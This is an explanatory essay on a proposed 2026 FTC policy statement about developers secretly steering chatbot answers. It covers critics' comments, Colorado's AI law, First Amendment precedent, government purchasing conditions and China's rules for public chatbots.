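The statement still appears to be a proposal. The public comment period closed on 31 July 2026, and the Federal Register entry gives no effective date. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC intends to apply existing law, so the agency would still have to prove its case against a particular company.

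### Questions with no single best answer

The FTC accepts that people want more than accuracy from a chatbot. In a passage quoted in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the agency says that users may expect a balance of brevity, clarity, relevance and accuracy, and that some will ask for something deliberately inaccurate because it is entertaining.

The proposal gives little guidance on questions without a single correct answer. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) cites a footnote where the FTC admits that the line around bias "may be difficult to draw". The agency says only that a company crosses it by forcing a system to put a single ideological objective above everything else. Few real cases would be that extreme. For example, a developer that asks its model to give slightly more space to the case for group redress favors one side without making that the model's overriding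 objective.

In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) objects that the FTC assumes every request has one best output against which it can measure distortion. The agency's own examples of how people use chatbots include relationships, personal development and spirituality, where many answers are defensible. Under its 1983 policy on deception, the agency generally won't act against subjective claims or correctly stated opinions, because they can't be shown to be true or false.

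The FTC could reply that a company can deceive people about a chatbot's answers even when the answers are not false. If a company secretly trains a chatbot to argue that groups have no claim to redress, nobody can prove the chatbot wrong, but the company has still hidden that training. This reply avoids the problem of moral truth, but it requires evidence that consumers expect a chatbot to have no such lean.

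According to a figure the FTC cites, more than 90 per cent of users don't check AI answers. Sayyed points out that this is evidence of reliance, not of what people believe about a model's training. Luettgau and colleagues found that most British voters who used chatbots for politics thought the chatbots were neutral. That finding is more relevant, but the FTC would still need to show what American consumers understood from a particular company's claims.

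### "Historical injustices", equity and Colorado

The FTC's main example is a company that secretly trains its model to distort factual answers "to correct what the developer believes are 'historical injustices' in the facts". The principle is reasonable, since a model that inflated Harvard's Black enrolment figures to make up for past discrimination would be giving a false answer, however good the motive. But Sayyed notes that the FTC's main evidence of companies doing such things is one news article about an employee's remarks.

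Others fear that officials would also apply the principle to true statements. Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* warns that the agency could punish a company whose model included information about slavery. This goes beyond the FTC's example, which concerns distorted answers to factual questions. The danger is greater when officials have to judge emphasis, because two accurate answers about the history of university admissions could give very different amounts of space to segregation.

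The FTC's concern about equity comes mainly from Colorado's original AI law, which dealt with discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care, education and essential government services. In April 2026, xAI sued to stop the law, the US Justice Department joined the case, and a federal court blocked enforcement. In May, Colorado replaced the law with a reduced version due to take effect in January 2027.

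The FTC argues that the new law still exposes developers to liability for discriminatory outcomes. It says a company might therefore "suppress accuracy and interpose other objectives, such as so-called 'equity'", without telling anyone. The NCLC, a consumer law group, disputes this in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, saying that the FTC wrongly treats any attempt to remove bias as a loss of accuracy.

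Either side can be right, depending on the facts. Suppose 60 of every 100 applicants in each of two groups would do a job well, but managers have been hiring 60 from the first group and 40 from the second. A model that copies the managers rejects at least 20 good workers in the second group, so correcting it could make it more accurate. Now suppose 60 in the first group and 40 in the second would do the job well, and the model has to accept 50 from each. It will reject at least 10 good workers from the first group and accept at least 10 poor ones from the second. The FTC's worry applies only to this second case.

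Colorado's law is also an odd main example for a policy about truthful answers, because the law concerns decisions about individuals, such as who gets a job or a place at university. A chatbot that explains the research on affirmative action isn't making that kind of decision.

The FTC says that federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Sayyed replies that a company could obey Colorado's law and tell users so. By the FTC's reasoning, adequate disclosure prevents deception, so the company could comply with both laws. Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC could answer that courts can also set aside state laws that obstruct a federal law's purpose. Colorado might pressure developers to make changes that they couldn't easily explain in full. The courts hadn't ruled on this theory when the FTC published its proposal.

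### The case for acting against hidden steering

Users can't see how a developer has trained a model, so they can't allow for an undisclosed slant. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) treats the integrity of AI answers as a matter of consumer protection because people use chatbots for financial, legal and medical help. The FTC has long held that search engines may deceive people if they don't label paid results. Szóka and colleagues oppose the proposal but accept that a chatbot's product advice can be deceptive if it depends on a hidden payment. Someone whose answer about immigration is slanted by a hidden instruction likewise doesn't know to discount the source.

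Hidden instructions of this kind already exist, as the May 2025 change to Grok showed. OpenAI's rules let a business use them to make its app argue against affirmative action. If the FTC applied its principle evenly, it would have to consider such a business as well as one that secretly promoted equity.

Sayyed supports several parts of the proposal, including its distinction between technical errors and deliberate steering, but objects that the FTC applies this distinction selectively. The FTC's examples of steering are equity, historical injustices and "left-wing ideology". In a footnote, the FTC exempts some safety refusals and cybersecurity limits without explaining why users would expect them. Sayyed wants the FTC to act only when it can show that consumers had a specific expectation and that the departure from it mattered, whatever the company's aim. This would keep the useful part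 of the proposal, but proving what consumers expected would take much more work.

### The free speech objections

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, who argue that no model has an unaltered truthful state, also object that the proposal would make the government an arbiter of truth. They imagine the same policy applied to newspapers. An agency would announce that newspapers claim to report the truth and that readers rely on them. A newspaper that put ideology before accuracy would then have to change its editorial practices or carry a prominent warning that satisfied the agency. The groups argue that most Americans would see this as censorship, even if they agreed with the agency about a particular newspaper.

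The legal objection rests on the First Amendment, which protects free speech from the government. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the defendant had falsely claimed at a public meeting to have received the Congressional Medal of Honor. The Supreme Court struck down the law that made this lie a crime, and the leading opinion rejected any general First Amendment exception for false statements. The case makes it hard for the FTC to punish an answer simply for being false. But the First Amendment does not protect fraud, so the agency can still pursue a company that lies to sell its product.

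*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned state restrictions on how social media companies select and arrange posts. Texas wanted to correct feeds that it thought were skewed against conservatives. The Supreme Court held that it is not the government's job to decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression". The FTC's proposal is closely parallel, since AI developers also choose what their systems present and how, but a model differs from a feed in that it generates new text. Justice Barrett raised AI as an open question in a separate opinion.

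The FTC would probably answer that it is policing misleading advertising, not the chatbot's opinions. Szóka and colleagues doubt that it can separate the two. In 2004, campaigners asked the agency to investigate Fox News's slogan, "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, then the FTC's chairman, declined because nobody could assess the complaint without assessing the news itself. Encyclopedias made even grander promises, such as Britannica's 1910 offer of the "sum of human knowledge".

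This is a good argument against treating a phrase such as "truth-seeking" as an enforceable promise, but a weaker one against enforcing a specific claim about how a company built its product. If a company advertised that its chatbot had no instructions favouring a political party, and its internal files contained such an instruction, the FTC could prove the claim false without judging the chatbot's answers. Sayyed similarly proposes limiting the agency to checking whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted named sources or avoided specified data.

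In 1967, the FTC acted against the publisher Rodale Press for advertisements that led readers to believe a health encyclopedia would let them prevent most diseases, but it didn't challenge the statements inside the book.

The companies' warnings about mistakes don't tell users that a company has deliberately steered its model. ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others tell users that answers may be wrong, and concludes that the FTC may have little basis for a case. But someone who knows that a chatbot sometimes gets dates wrong has no reason to suspect that the company has instructed it to leave out evidence about wages.

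Disclosure requirements can also create a free speech problem. The government has more freedom to make businesses state uncontroversial facts than to make them issue statements on disputed matters. It might be able to require a company to say that its model is instructed to reduce group differences in loan decisions, but requiring the company to say that it puts ideology before accuracy would make it adopt the government's side of a dispute.

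Some of the proposal's critics share the administration's dislike of state AI laws. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) agrees that different rules in 50 states would burden developers, and counts more than 1,800 pending AI-related laws nationwide. But it opposes "algorithmic speech policing" and wants the FTC to deal only with state laws that interfere with interstate commerce. The Cato Institute also objects that the FTC could punish a company for having a different view of truth or objectivity. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) reports that a former FTC lawyer sarcastically asked for a quarterly "schedule of values" so that companies would know which opinions to support.

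A later administration could also use the power for opposite ends. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF imagine a future FTC that accuses a company of suppressing accurate information about climate science, vaccine safety or American history. Under the same policy, one administration might call it ideological distortion to emphasize Hispanic applicants' lost wages in an answer about affirmative action, and the next might call it distortion to leave them out. Officials would find this much harder to do with a registration deadline, because both parties can check it against the same record.

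### The government as buyer and as regulator

Many of these objections are weaker when the government is only a customer. An agency has to choose a model by some criteria, and may reasonably want one that reports evidence accurately and doesn't give its staff political opinions. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that the July 2025 order may be lawful for models the government buys. A company that refuses the order's conditions can still sell to everyone else, but one that breaks the FTC's standard risks legal action over its sales to the public.

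The White House drew the same distinction in July 2025, when it said the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how private models work. Less than five months later, it directed the FTC to prepare a policy that would apply to those models.

A lawful purchasing condition can still be bad policy. If companies make their models play down findings that an administration dislikes, officials who use those models will make worse decisions. The condition can also affect the public if changing one model for everybody is cheaper than maintaining a separate government version. The order reduces this risk by letting companies meet its transparency requirement with system instructions, specifications or test results. Agencies could reduce it further by running turnabout tests on the work their staff do, such as summarising evaluations of government programmes, and publishing the results.

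### China's rules for public chatbots

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, not only to those the government buys. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, undermines national unity or damages the country's image. They must also make answers more accurate and reliable, which conflicts with the other requirements when an accurate answer would embarrass the state.

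Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under a technical standard first published in 2024, developers must prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history. A chatbot must therefore answer some political questions rather than refuse everything to do with China, and its answers must also satisfy the content rules.

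The FTC would let an American company keep giving slanted answers if it told users about the slant clearly enough, but a Chinese company must follow the content rules whatever it discloses. American law even protects a company that leaves out material the Chinese government dislikes. ICLE describes a New York case in which people accused the Chinese search engine Baidu of censoring pro-democracy speech. A federal court found that penalising Baidu under New York law would conflict with its editorial discretion. The same principle would protect a rival search engine that put pro-democracy pages at the top.

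In a 2026 experiment by Alali and colleagues, the Chinese model DeepSeek's answers never departed from China's position on the South China Sea. This would be expected if the rules shaped the answers, but it doesn't prove that they did. DeepSeek may have been trained on more Chinese documents that support that position, and the researchers had no version of the model built without the rules to compare it with.

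A better test would compare how Chinese and foreign models answer both politically sensitive and harmless questions about China. If the Chinese models refused more often or made more mistakes only on the sensitive questions, a general difference in training text or ability would be a less likely explanation.
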